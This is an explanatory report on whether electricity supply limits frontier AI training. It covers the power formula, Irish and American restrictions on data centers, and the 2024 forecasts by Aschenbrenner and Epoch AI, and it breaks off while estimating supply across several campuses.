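# Electricity supply as the predicted limit on frontier AI training: the forecasts, the responses and the record to 2026

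## How electricity sets the size of a training run

An AI model is the product of a training run, a single long computation in which thousands of specialized chips process text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers. The electricity this requires has grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew about 22 megawatts. Two years later, Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 in a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts. Both figures come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit, commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI. From 2024 on, several forecasters argued that electricity would be the first physical limit on the growth of training runs.

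Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or a cluster performs them. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Analysts often convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

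### Power, energy and a steady supply

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. An electricity meter measures energy, which is power multiplied by time.

American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, which EPRI converts to an average of around 20 GW. Epoch AI, in its 2024 study of the limits to AI scaling, estimated their capacity at about 40 GW, because data centers draw only around half of their rated power on average. Utilities have to plan for the higher number, since lines and transformers must be able to carry the peak load.

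A data center's IT power is the draw of its servers, network switches and other computing equipment; its facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. In Epoch AI's breakdown for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its AI chips use. Other IT equipment raises that figure by 14%, and cooling and electrical losses raise the result by a further 40% at full load. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt the chips use, so the chips account for about 40% of the total. A company that announces a "1 GW" data center may mean either IT or facility power, and on these figures facility power is 40% higher.

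A training cluster needs its power in one place because its chips constantly depend on each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta split the model and the data across as many as 16,384 H100s in a cluster that fitted inside one data center building. The eight chips in each server exchanged partial results over a dedicated link, and the whole cluster synchronized after every training step. A slow chip could delay thousands of others, and a failed one could force the entire job to restart. In 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, but still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

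A training run could still be completed if the power cut out for an hour every evening, since the cluster saves its progress regularly and can resume, but thousands of expensive chips would sit idle during each outage. The need for constant power is therefore partly financial, and for the same reason EPRI expects owners to keep their clusters busy with other work between runs. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the think tank interface, likens a 100–300 MW AI cluster to an energy-intensive industrial plant. However, the load fluctuates over seconds. When all the chips pause together to save progress or wait for data, the site's draw can change by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta called an ongoing challenge for larger models.

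Developers can loosen the one-place requirement with multi-site training, in which one run spans several campuses that optical fiber connects. (A campus is one site with one or more data center buildings.)

### The formula

The power that a run needs follows from five quantities:

power = training FLOP ÷ (duration × utilization × peak FLOP per joule) × site overhead

A joule is one watt for one second, so the result is in watts when the duration is in seconds. Dividing the training FLOP by the duration gives the speed the cluster must sustain. Dividing that speed by utilization gives the peak speed the developer must install, and dividing the peak speed by peak FLOP per joule gives the chips' power draw in watts. The overhead then adds the power used by everything else on the site.

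Rising training compute has driven the growth in power demand. EPRI finds that, among models in the top ten by training compute at release, compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as GPT-4.

Training runs have also become longer, and a longer run needs fewer chips at a time for a given amount of computation. Epoch AI finds that the largest language models' training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a developer would do better to start later with better tools than to train for more than about nine months. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, though the estimate spans 2025 to 2029.

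Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Large runs typically reach 30–40%, and EPRI sees no clear trend because engineers keep improving the software but bigger clusters lose more time to communication. Raising utilization does not cut energy use proportionally, because a busier chip draws more power. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of chip and found that power rises linearly with utilization as long as arithmetic is the bottleneck. They tested single chips, so their result does not account for the network of a real cluster. The formula uses the chip's rated power regardless of utilization, so it gives the capacity a site must have, which is higher than the site's average power draw.

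Peak FLOP per joule measures the efficiency of the chip. EPRI cites estimates that it has grown by 26% a year across a broad set of chips sold since 2010, and by 40% a year across nine chips that AI developers have used widely since 2019. Efficiency also depends on the number format. An H100's rated speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers have begun to switch to 8-bit.

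Site overhead cannot fall much further. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, measures the part due to cooling and losses. Average PUE fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and it cannot go below 1. New AI sites do better than average; Uptime Institute, which surveys the data center industry, assumes 1.3 for them. The rest of the overhead, from processors and network equipment around the AI chips, is larger and has no established trend.

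Training compute grows fourfold each year, while runs lengthen by 26% and chips become 40% more efficient, so the power needed should grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.3, each year. The observed factor is 2.1 to 2.2. EPRI warns that these rates are not independent. A developer that gets more efficient chips may use them to train a larger model instead of saving power, and one that cannot lengthen its runs may accept slower growth in compute instead of building a bigger cluster.

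### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its largest model of 2024 to test the formula, although the model is small by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI starts with the H100's rating of 700 watts and multiplies it by 1.96 for servers and network and by 1.2 for the site. The result is 1,646 watts per chip, which Epoch AI rounds up to 1,700. For 16,000 chips, that comes to 27 MW.

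This is probably a little high. xAI's Memphis site needed about 1,500 watts for each H100, and at that rate Meta's cluster would have needed 24 MW.

The training compute gives an independent check on the utilization term. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. The cluster therefore averaged 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each of its 16,000 chips. This is 40% of the H100's peak, within the range of 38–43% that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports. With these numbers, the formula gives 11 MW at the chips and, including overhead, 26 to 27 MW for the site.

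The utilization figure is somewhat uncertain, because EPRI's paper gives the run 90 days, which would imply a utilization of only 32%. Meta did part of the training on 8,192 chips, half the full number, which may explain some of the difference because each of those days added less compute.

Running at a full 27 MW for 72 days would use about 47,000 megawatt-hours. Meta could have used the same energy at half the power by training on half the chips for 144 days, but it would then have released the model ten weeks later.

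### From the power plant to the campus

Electricity reaches a campus through a chain of equipment. Transformers at the power plant raise the voltage so that transmission lines can carry the power a long way with small losses. Near the customer, a substation switches the power onto local lines and lowers the voltage, and transformers on the campus lower it again for the servers. Every part has a maximum load, so a region with spare generating capacity can still be unable to serve a new campus because one line or transformer on the way is already at its limit.

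A new project must therefore wait for a study before it connects. The list of waiting projects is called the interconnection queue. New power plants and large new consumers, such as data centers, wait in separate queues but go through similar steps, which Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes. The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand with the new project added, looks for overloads and estimates the cost of fixing them. If the applicant decides to continue after seeing the estimate, the operator works out the physical connection and sends a second estimate. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility starts construction.

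Much of the delay comes from applicants who drop out. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests filed since 2000, many of them speculative. Each study assumes that the upgrades for earlier projects will go ahead, so a withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for later projects. One 242 MW wind farm's share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million in this way after the farm had begun operating.

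The queue for power plants also affects consumers who have cleared their own queue. A grid operator needs enough firm capacity, which is the output it can count on when demand peaks. A solar farm adds little firm capacity on a winter evening. Works in Progress argues that America has the electricity and lacks only the connections, noting that 42% of capacity on the main Texas grid stood unused for half of 2024. That figure is good evidence of spare energy but weaker evidence of spare firm capacity. The same article reports that the Texas operator expects to fall short of peak demand in the summer of 2028.

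A developer has two main ways to shorten the wait. It can build on-site power plants that supply the data center directly, which the industry calls "behind the meter" generation. Or it can accept a flexible connection, which the utility grants on condition that the developer uses less power when the grid is short.

### Cap, delay and cost

A binding limit is the one constraint that, if loosened, would allow a larger training run. If a developer has 50 MW available but only enough chips to use 30 MW, chips are the binding limit, even if the 50 MW was hard to get. Long queues for power therefore do not by themselves show that electricity limits training.

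People who say that power limits AI may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that power caps the size of a run, because beyond some number of gigawatts a developer cannot get more in time at any reasonable price. By the formula, a 1 GW site full of H100s, running for 100 days at 40% utilization, could deliver about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 50 times the Llama run. With power capped at 1 GW, only better chips, longer runs or higher utilization would raise that figure. There would be evidence for a cap if the developers with the largest runs had paid for chips that sat unused for lack of power, and if runs grew as soon as more power arrived. A cap on one campus would not necessarily limit training, since a run could use several sites. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW while a frontier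 run could need 10 GW by 2030, and expects developers to link several sites.

Power may instead delay a run without reducing its eventual size. In that case, finished buildings and delivered chips would sit idle until a substation was ready, and a run of the intended scale would follow. On any single date, a delay is easy to mistake for a cap. With compute growing 4.2 times a year, a developer six months behind schedule has a run half the size of the trend. The two can be told apart only later, when it is clear whether the developer has caught up. Mark Zuckerberg's remark, quoted in Works in Progress, that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy is consistent with either.

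The mildest claim is that power makes training more expensive. Evidence for it would be a rising share of spending on electricity and generators while runs kept growing on schedule. That share starts low. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, Epoch AI's figure for data centers, the Llama run's electricity would have cost about $4 million, compared with $480 million for 16,000 chips at $30,000 each. Chips outlast a single run, so yearly costs make a fairer comparison. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the total cost is $8.5 million per megawatt each year. Electricity at the same 8.7 cents would be about a tenth of that, so doubling its price would raise the total by about a tenth.

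Ostrovsky infers from such figures that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. That holds where paying more gets power sooner, as with on-site turbines, but less well in American interconnection queues. These queues cost almost nothing to join and serve applicants in order of arrival, so a developer willing to pay ten times the going rate may still wait behind a project that will never be built.

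## From Dublin's connection freeze to the American ballot measures of 2026

Grid operators refused data centers before AI training was a significant load. Dublin's grid operator stopped offering them connections at the end of 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amsterdam and Singapore had paused new sites in 2019, and in 2022 the utility in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, ran short of transmission lines. The American refusals of 2026 came instead from residents, who voted to keep data centers out of their towns whether or not the grid could supply them.

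### The 2021 rules in Ireland

Dublin became a data center hub by relying on high-voltage circuits that Ireland built into the capital in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) from EirGrid, which operates the national transmission grid, these circuits let the region take on data centers without significant grid reinforcement. Peak demand on the whole island is only about 7.5 GW, so a single 1 GW campus would raise it by more than an eighth.

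By 2021 the grid was running out of spare capacity. Data centers had added demand equal to that of 140,000 households in each of the previous four years, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. There were too few power plants as well as too few lines, and EirGrid issued seven "amber alerts", which warn of tight supply, within 12 months.

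On 23 November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), ordered the grid operators to judge each application by four criteria, which the government later listed in an answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). The first was whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid. The second was whether the applicant could bring "dispatchable" generation or storage (equipment that runs on request) at least equal to its own demand. The third was whether the site could draw less from the grid when asked by switching to its own generators, and the fourth was whether it could do so by using less electricity.

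Just before Christmas, EirGrid began telling data centre operators that it would connect no new facilities in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Reports differ on how firm this was. Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes* says EirGrid went back to judging Dublin applications case by case after a call from the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that seeks to attract foreign investors. RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* says EirGrid offered case-by-case treatment only outside Dublin. Any retreat changed little in practice, since EirGrid still classed greater Dublin as "fully constrained" in May 2026.

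The government told parliament that the 2021 direction "did not constitute a moratorium". Industry lawyers disagreed, and William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the net effect as a de facto moratorium. The lawyers' description is more useful for Dublin, because the first criterion counted against any applicant there, whatever the applicant could offer on the other three.

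### Consumption kept rising

The freeze stopped new contracts but left the old ones in force, and companies kept filling the sites they already had. According to the CSO, the national statistics office, Irish data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, while everyone else's consumption rose by 2%. Data centers used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015 and 14% in 2021, the year of the freeze.

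Ireland's total electricity consumption grew by 34% in the decade to 2025, reaching 32,986 gigawatt-hours, according to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026). On these figures, data centers account for about three quarters of the increase.

Existing contracts allow data centers to use more power than they do now. EirGrid has signed connection agreements for 2 GW of data centers, mostly around Dublin, while data center consumption in 2025 averaged about 0.9 GW. EirGrid forecasts that contracted demand alone will reach 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The forecast may be too high, because it puts data center consumption in 2025 at 9.4 terawatt-hours and the statistics office metered 7.7, although the two figures may not cover the same sites.

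Companies without a contract were worse off. In June 2025 an executive of Equinix, which rents out data center space, said that several Irish sites serving smaller tenants were close to full, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). EirGrid surveyed the market for the regulator and found interest in a further 6 GW, enough to double the system's peak demand. Companies could express interest for free, so 6 GW is an upper bound on the demand the freeze held back.

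### The turn to gas

Some developers who could not get enough power from the electricity grid applied to the gas grid instead, planning to burn the gas in generators on site. By June 2025, eleven data centers had contracts for a gas connection, but four of them were still waiting to be connected. Another fifteen had been waiting up to three years for a decision.

Government policy discourages "islanded" data centers, which have no connection to the electricity grid and run mainly on their own fossil fuel. Few of the data centers applying for gas connections seem to be islanded. The government told the Oireachtas in 2023 that it expected most of them to be connected to the electricity grid too, though the gas network operator had no data on this.

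By 2026 the gas network was also a concern. A CRU analysis found that 17 planned data centers would use as much gas as around 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has. In the Irish Examiner's *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas could repel further*, Rory Monaghan, an energy engineer at the University of Galway, blamed poor grid planning. He argued that the country had pushed data centers toward gas by not matching growth in demand with new generation and transmission.

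The regulator's own rules also contributed. As Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction On Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026) notes, the CRU accepts that requiring data centers to bring generation may raise gas demand. In June 2026 it proposed making new large gas connections interruptible until the network has been reinforced, so that the network operator could cut them off in a shortage. The proposal exempts gas-fired generators that sell into the wholesale electricity market, which may include many of the plants that data centers now have to build.

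### The policy of December 2025

The CRU replaced the 2021 criteria on 12 December 2025, after a consultation that began in February. Applications already in progress stay under the old rules. The terms for new applications depend on the site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). The policy measures this capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data center one MVA is close to one megawatt.

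A site of 10 MVA or more must provide dispatchable generation or storage that matches its full import capacity, either on site or nearby on the grid. Only the plant's firm capacity counts toward this requirement, and the plant must sell into the wholesale market so that it serves the whole system as well as the data center. The site cannot increase its draw until the matching plant is running, and if the plant is later unreliable, the grid operator will reduce the site's allowance. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA must have generation behind the meter, and smaller sites are exempt.

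Every site of 1 MVA or more must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with new renewable electricity generated in the Republic. The CRU allows six years for this and excludes wind and solar farms that have received state support, so that a developer cannot comply by buying the output of an existing one.

In return, a complying data center is exempt from mandatory cuts when the system runs short. Ireland thus asks developers to add capacity, whereas the American utilities that began offering flexible connections in 2025 ask them to use less power at critical hours.

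The policy formally ended the freeze, but Dublin stayed closed to new data centers, mainly because of the generation requirement. When a fault occurs on a line, every generator nearby feeds current into it, and the circuit breakers must be able to interrupt the total. Around Dublin that total is already too high for the equipment, so EirGrid cannot accept new generators there on the lower-voltage parts of the transmission grid. The policy therefore requires data centers to bring power plants that would make the problem worse. The remedy is a larger 400-kilovolt network in the region, which would let EirGrid divide the lower-voltage grid into sections. Some of that work is close to construction, but EirGrid is still planning the rest.

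EirGrid estimates that Galway, Limerick and Cork, in the west of the country, could each take 50 to 100 MW of new data centers, or 150 to 300 MW in all, and possibly more where a wind or solar farm connects at the same point. The upper figure for each city is smaller than the 150 MW site where xAI trained Grok 3. EirGrid also warns that many of the substations have so much work scheduled that new connections may have to wait until the mid-2030s.

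Irish data centers have at times cut their demand together when voltage dipped, which disturbs the frequency of the whole island's grid. EirGrid wants that problem solved before it connects more data centers, and it lists the fluctuating load of AI data centers as a further risk.

### Amsterdam, Singapore and Northern Virginia

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers because the buildings were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. They lifted the pause a year later. Amsterdam then confined new sites to designated areas, set an efficiency standard and capped total growth. In 2022 the Dutch government suspended permits for the largest sites nationwide, after a dispute over a campus that Meta planned in the town of Zeewolde and later abandoned.

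Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Existing ones used about 7% of its electricity, and the city-state has little land and few sources of low-carbon power. The government announced the end of the pause in 2022, awarded about 80 MW of capacity to four bidders in 2023, and promised at least 300 MW more in 2024. By then many developers had gone across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which had grown from almost no data centers in 2021 to one of Southeast Asia's largest markets.

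In July 2022 Dominion Energy, the local utility in Northern Virginia, told developers in eastern Loudoun County that it could not supply new sites as planned and that some might wait until 2026. Dominion had enough generation but too few transmission lines into the area. Within months it was connecting customers again, in some cases with only part of the power they had asked for, while it built new lines.

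In all these places the authorities were rationing something scarce locally, and demand returned as soon as they offered more. Virginia recovered fastest because its constraint was confined to part of one county on a very large grid, and a few new lines could relieve it. Ireland and Singapore are islands with small power systems, so they could not solve the problem this way.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

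In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, classifies 28 as restrictions and 13 as measures that would have favored data centers. Voters approved 27 of the restrictions and rejected all 13 favorable measures. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), was therefore not quite right to describe all 41 as proposals to restrict construction.

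| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | approved |
| Zoning rules for unzoned land | 2 | approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | approved |
| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | approved |
| Review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | defeated |
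| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | defeated |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | defeated |
| Data centers as a permitted use of a named area | 1 | defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | defeated |

Of the 41 measures, nine were purely advisory and 20 closed a community to some or all data centers, three of them for only six months. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

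Several of the Ohio bans apply only above 25 MW, so they would still allow data centers that serve local businesses. They might also have allowed the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which drew about 22 MW, but they rule out anything a leading developer would build for training today.

Electricity was only one of the objections. Voters told reporters they worried about water, noise, land and the strain on local utilities. A ban therefore does not show that a town lacked power, and a new substation would not necessarily change the result.

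A few of the contests involved sites large enough for frontier training. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote before the city can approve any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus. Ballotpedia News also lists a Wisconsin campus that the developer Vantage is planning for OpenAI and Oracle, which is estimated to need 3.5 GW. Before November, voters elsewhere had chosen limits on data centers in all six other local measures they decided.

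### Moratoria and lawsuits

Councils adopted moratoria before voters took up the issue. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project whose developer would not name the eventual user. Moratoria usually give officials time to write zoning rules. They apply to new applications, so construction that already has permits continues.

A state moratorium would close far more land to data centers. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called, 12 supported bans or moratoria and 32 wanted tighter rules of some kind. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, made the count, which ABC News reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all important data center states. In Wisconsin, governor-elect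 David Crowley first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from a Republican opponent.

In early December 2026 these were still campaign promises, and the newly elected governors had not yet taken office. Crowley was also discussing milder measures, such as disclosing water and energy use and protecting other customers' bills. The industry's trade association expects the winners to try to keep their promises and warns that communities will lose tax revenue.

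Developers can also challenge a refusal in court. In September 2025, the township board of Saline, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law limits local governments' power to exclude such uses. The township settled within weeks, and at the end of October OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced a campus of more than 1 GW on the site. A small community may not be able to afford to defend its decision against a well-funded plaintiff. A state legislature's decision is harder to challenge because the legislature can change the law on which such a suit relies.

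### Moved, shrunk or abandoned

Refusals have ended some projects, but the companies behind them have mostly kept building. Meta's campus at Zeewolde was never built. Singapore gave its successful bidders only small allocations, and much of the demand they could not serve there moved to Johor. In Ireland, some projects kept their sites and sought gas connections.

The American cases look similar. Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after local opposition, but continued with a far larger AI campus in Mount Pleasant, in the same county. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a project in August 2025, the developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and changed the design to use much less water. Developers who give up quietly attract less attention, so the true share of abandoned projects is probably higher than these well-known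 cases suggest.

The European evidence on AI training is indirect. Data Centre Review's *Data centres consumed 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025* (2026) attributes the Irish growth to cloud computing and to colocation, in which companies rent space for their own servers. These customers often need to be near their users or other networks to keep response times short. A training run has no users waiting and can take place wherever there is power. Dublin's freeze therefore hurt customers who had reason to be there, but a developer planning a training run could have gone elsewhere.

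A town's ban has limited effect because the developer can build elsewhere. Finding another site and getting permission there may take a year or more if the new site has to join an interconnection queue from the beginning. By the definitions used earlier, that is a delay, with some added cost. Refusals would be a cap only if they closed most of the places that can supply a gigawatt, and the November votes covered a few dozen communities.

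Statewide moratoria in Texas, Ohio and Georgia would come much closer. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expect the new governors to slow construction. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists opposition alongside shortages of skilled labor and equipment as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies. A developer that has already ordered turbines and transformers for one site loses more if opposition forces it to start again at another.

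## 2024: forecasts that power would be the first limit

The Dublin freeze and the American town votes held back data centers of every kind. In the spring of 2024, people in and around the AI industry began to predict that electricity would also limit the size of individual training runs. By August, Epoch AI had calculated an estimate of that limit.

### Zuckerberg, NextEra and the forums

In an April 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, how long AI models could keep growing. Zuckerberg expected developers to run into energy constraints before more investment stopped being worthwhile. He said the chip shortage, which had held back even companies with money to spend, was easing. A big data center at the time drew about 150 MW, and nobody had built one of 1 GW. New power plants and transmission lines need permits from a heavily regulated system,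 and he said they would take many years.

When Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem, Zuckerberg answered that the constraint was time. He said a gigawatt data center was "only a matter of time" but would not come the next year. He was predicting a delay, and named no size that developers could never reach. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Zuckerberg had "confirmed" that energy was already the largest bottleneck. He had mostly been talking about the future, though he also said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

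Two months later John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, told Bloomberg that technology companies had asked him for sites that could take 5 GW, about as much as the city of Miami uses. In the interview, carried in EnergyNow's *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities* (2024), he said some American sites could accommodate 1 GW, but finding one for 5 GW would take some work. In McKinsey's *‘A technology company that delivers electricity’*, Ketchum equates 1 GW with a campus of 1,000 acres. At that ratio, a 5 GW site would cover about 20 square kilometers.

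Ketchum had a commercial interest in the subject. The same month, he called NextEra's wind and solar farms with existing grid connections an enormous advantage in winning data center business (Good 2024, S&P Global). His estimate of what was possible grew with demand. By April 2026, according to Energy Central, NextEra was concentrating on hubs of 2 to 5 GW, and Ketchum said projects of 200 to 300 MW no longer satisfied data center customers.

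In 2024, people on internet forums estimated AI's power demand from chip sales. One estimate assumed that American data centers would install 5 million H100s a year for three years, each drawing 2 kilowatts including its share of the site's other power use. That comes to 30 GW, or 6% of the roughly 500 GW that American power plants generate on average. Since a gas plant takes two or three years to build, construction would have had to start almost immediately. Other participants objected that 500 GW is only an average. The country has more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity, and a data center that agreed to shut down at peak hours could use some of the idle capacity at other times. However, the owners of AI chips want to run them around the clock. The estimate covered all AI chips in the country, so it is little help in judging how large a single training run could be.

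### Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest projection of the year in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he estimated at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and projected tenfold growth every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
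|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

These are order-of-magnitude figures. The power column assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than a real H100 needs when site overhead is included. The power figure in the first row is about half of the 22 MW that EPRI gives for GPT-4. The figure in the last row would be more than a fifth of American electricity production.

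Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, ahead of chips. He thought it was already the binding constraint for clusters of 1 GW and above, because long-term contracts tied up most generating capacity and little was spare. He wrote that developers were willing to spend the money and were now asking where to find 10 GW.

Aschenbrenner also thought natural gas could solve the problem. By his count, about 1,200 new wells would supply a 100 GW cluster, and 40 drilling rigs could finish them in less than a year. The power plants would cost around $100 billion and take about two years to build. The well count looks low, because his own figures for gas use and output per well imply 1,400 to 2,400 wells. The same rigs would need one to two years to drill that many, which is still fast compared with building a transmission line.

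Aschenbrenner thought the real obstacles were political, namely slow permitting and the climate commitments of governments and technology companies. He warned that developers would build in the Middle East if these obstacles remained. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay, rates its forecasts for specific dates as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and his remedy for the power shortage depended on politics.

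Ketchum disagreed about gas. He told Bloomberg that new gas plants were much more expensive than renewables, took too long to connect and relied on pipelines that were hard to build. He expected wind and solar farms with batteries, which NextEra sells, to meet most of the new demand, but by 2026 NextEra was also building gas plants.

### Epoch AI's demand estimate: 6 GW

Epoch AI asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Its starting point was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on a 27 MW cluster. If computation grew 4.1-fold a year for six years, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

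The power needed grows much less, because three improvements offset part of the increase. The energy efficiency of training chips had risen by 28% a year since 2010, a rate that would multiply it by 4 over six years. Meta had trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, and switching to 8-bit would double the computation per watt. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year. At that rate, a run in 2030 would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months, and would need a third of the power at any one time.

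Together these make a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times Llama's power is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI rounds up to 6.

The result depends heavily on each factor. If developers kept to 16-bit numbers, the 2030 run would need about 11 GW, and if runs stayed at 72 days, it would need 17 GW. Developers can gain from the switch to 8-bit only once. Moving to 4-bit numbers might halve the power again, but Epoch AI left this out because it was unclear whether 4-bit training would be useful in practice.

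Aschenbrenner's figure for 2030 is about 18 times higher, even though he assumed slower growth in computing, 1,000-fold from 2024 to 2030. Part of the gap comes from the starting point, because his 2024 cluster drew 100 MW and Llama's drew 27 MW. The remaining factor of almost five arises because he assumed that efficiency would not improve further and training runs would not get longer, so power grew as fast as computing. His starting point was closer to the scale of the most ambitious developer, xAI, which soon used a 150 MW site for Grok 3.

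Six gigawatts is small next to the 1,200 GW of generating capacity in the United States, but no single customer had ever drawn that much. The most power-hungry industrial plants, such as aluminum smelters, draw about 1 GW at most. The difficulty was therefore to deliver that much power to one site, or else to spread the training across several.

### Supply at one campus: 1 to 5 GW

Epoch AI first considered putting the data center next to a power plant. Amazon had done this in Pennsylvania, where it had a contract for up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear plant. At least 27 American plants are larger, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam in Washington state, but other customers have probably contracted for much of their output. The researchers found only two plants of more than 3 GW built since 2000, and the more recent one, in Florida, took about five years from permit to completion.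 They concluded that no existing or planned plant was likely to supply more than 3 GW to a data center on its site by 2030, although a determined company might build its own plant.

Anything larger would have to draw on the grid. Epoch AI used Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, as a guide to what a regional network can carry. Its nearly 300 data centers had connections for about 5 GW, and Dominion, the main utility, expected demand to grow by about 10% a year, which would bring the region to around 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI took this as a rough ceiling for any training run on a local grid, since a run of that size would need almost as much power as all the region's data centers combined.

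The third piece of evidence was what companies had said they wanted. According to press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW by 2030. The estimate also used Ketchum's remarks about 1 GW and 5 GW sites.

From this evidence, Epoch AI derived a range of 2 to 5 GW, which it widened to 1 to 5 GW in its summary. The upper end has weaker support because it relies on a plan known only from press reports and on a statement by Ketchum. Epoch AI cites him for the view that facilities of 1 to 5 GW are viable in some places, but he had said only that a 5 GW site would take work to find. The Virginia figures don't establish the upper end either, because a grid that serves 300 separate buildings may not have the lines to bring the same power to one.

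A single 5 GW campus would also only just keep up with the trend. A developer would need to train for more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but elsewhere in the same study Epoch AI assumes that runs will last nine months at most. A 100-day run would reach 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a third of the target.

### Supply across several campuses: 2 to 45 GW

A training run spread over several campuses could draw on several regional grids. To estimate how much power one developer could get this way, Epoch AI started with all the data centers in the United States.

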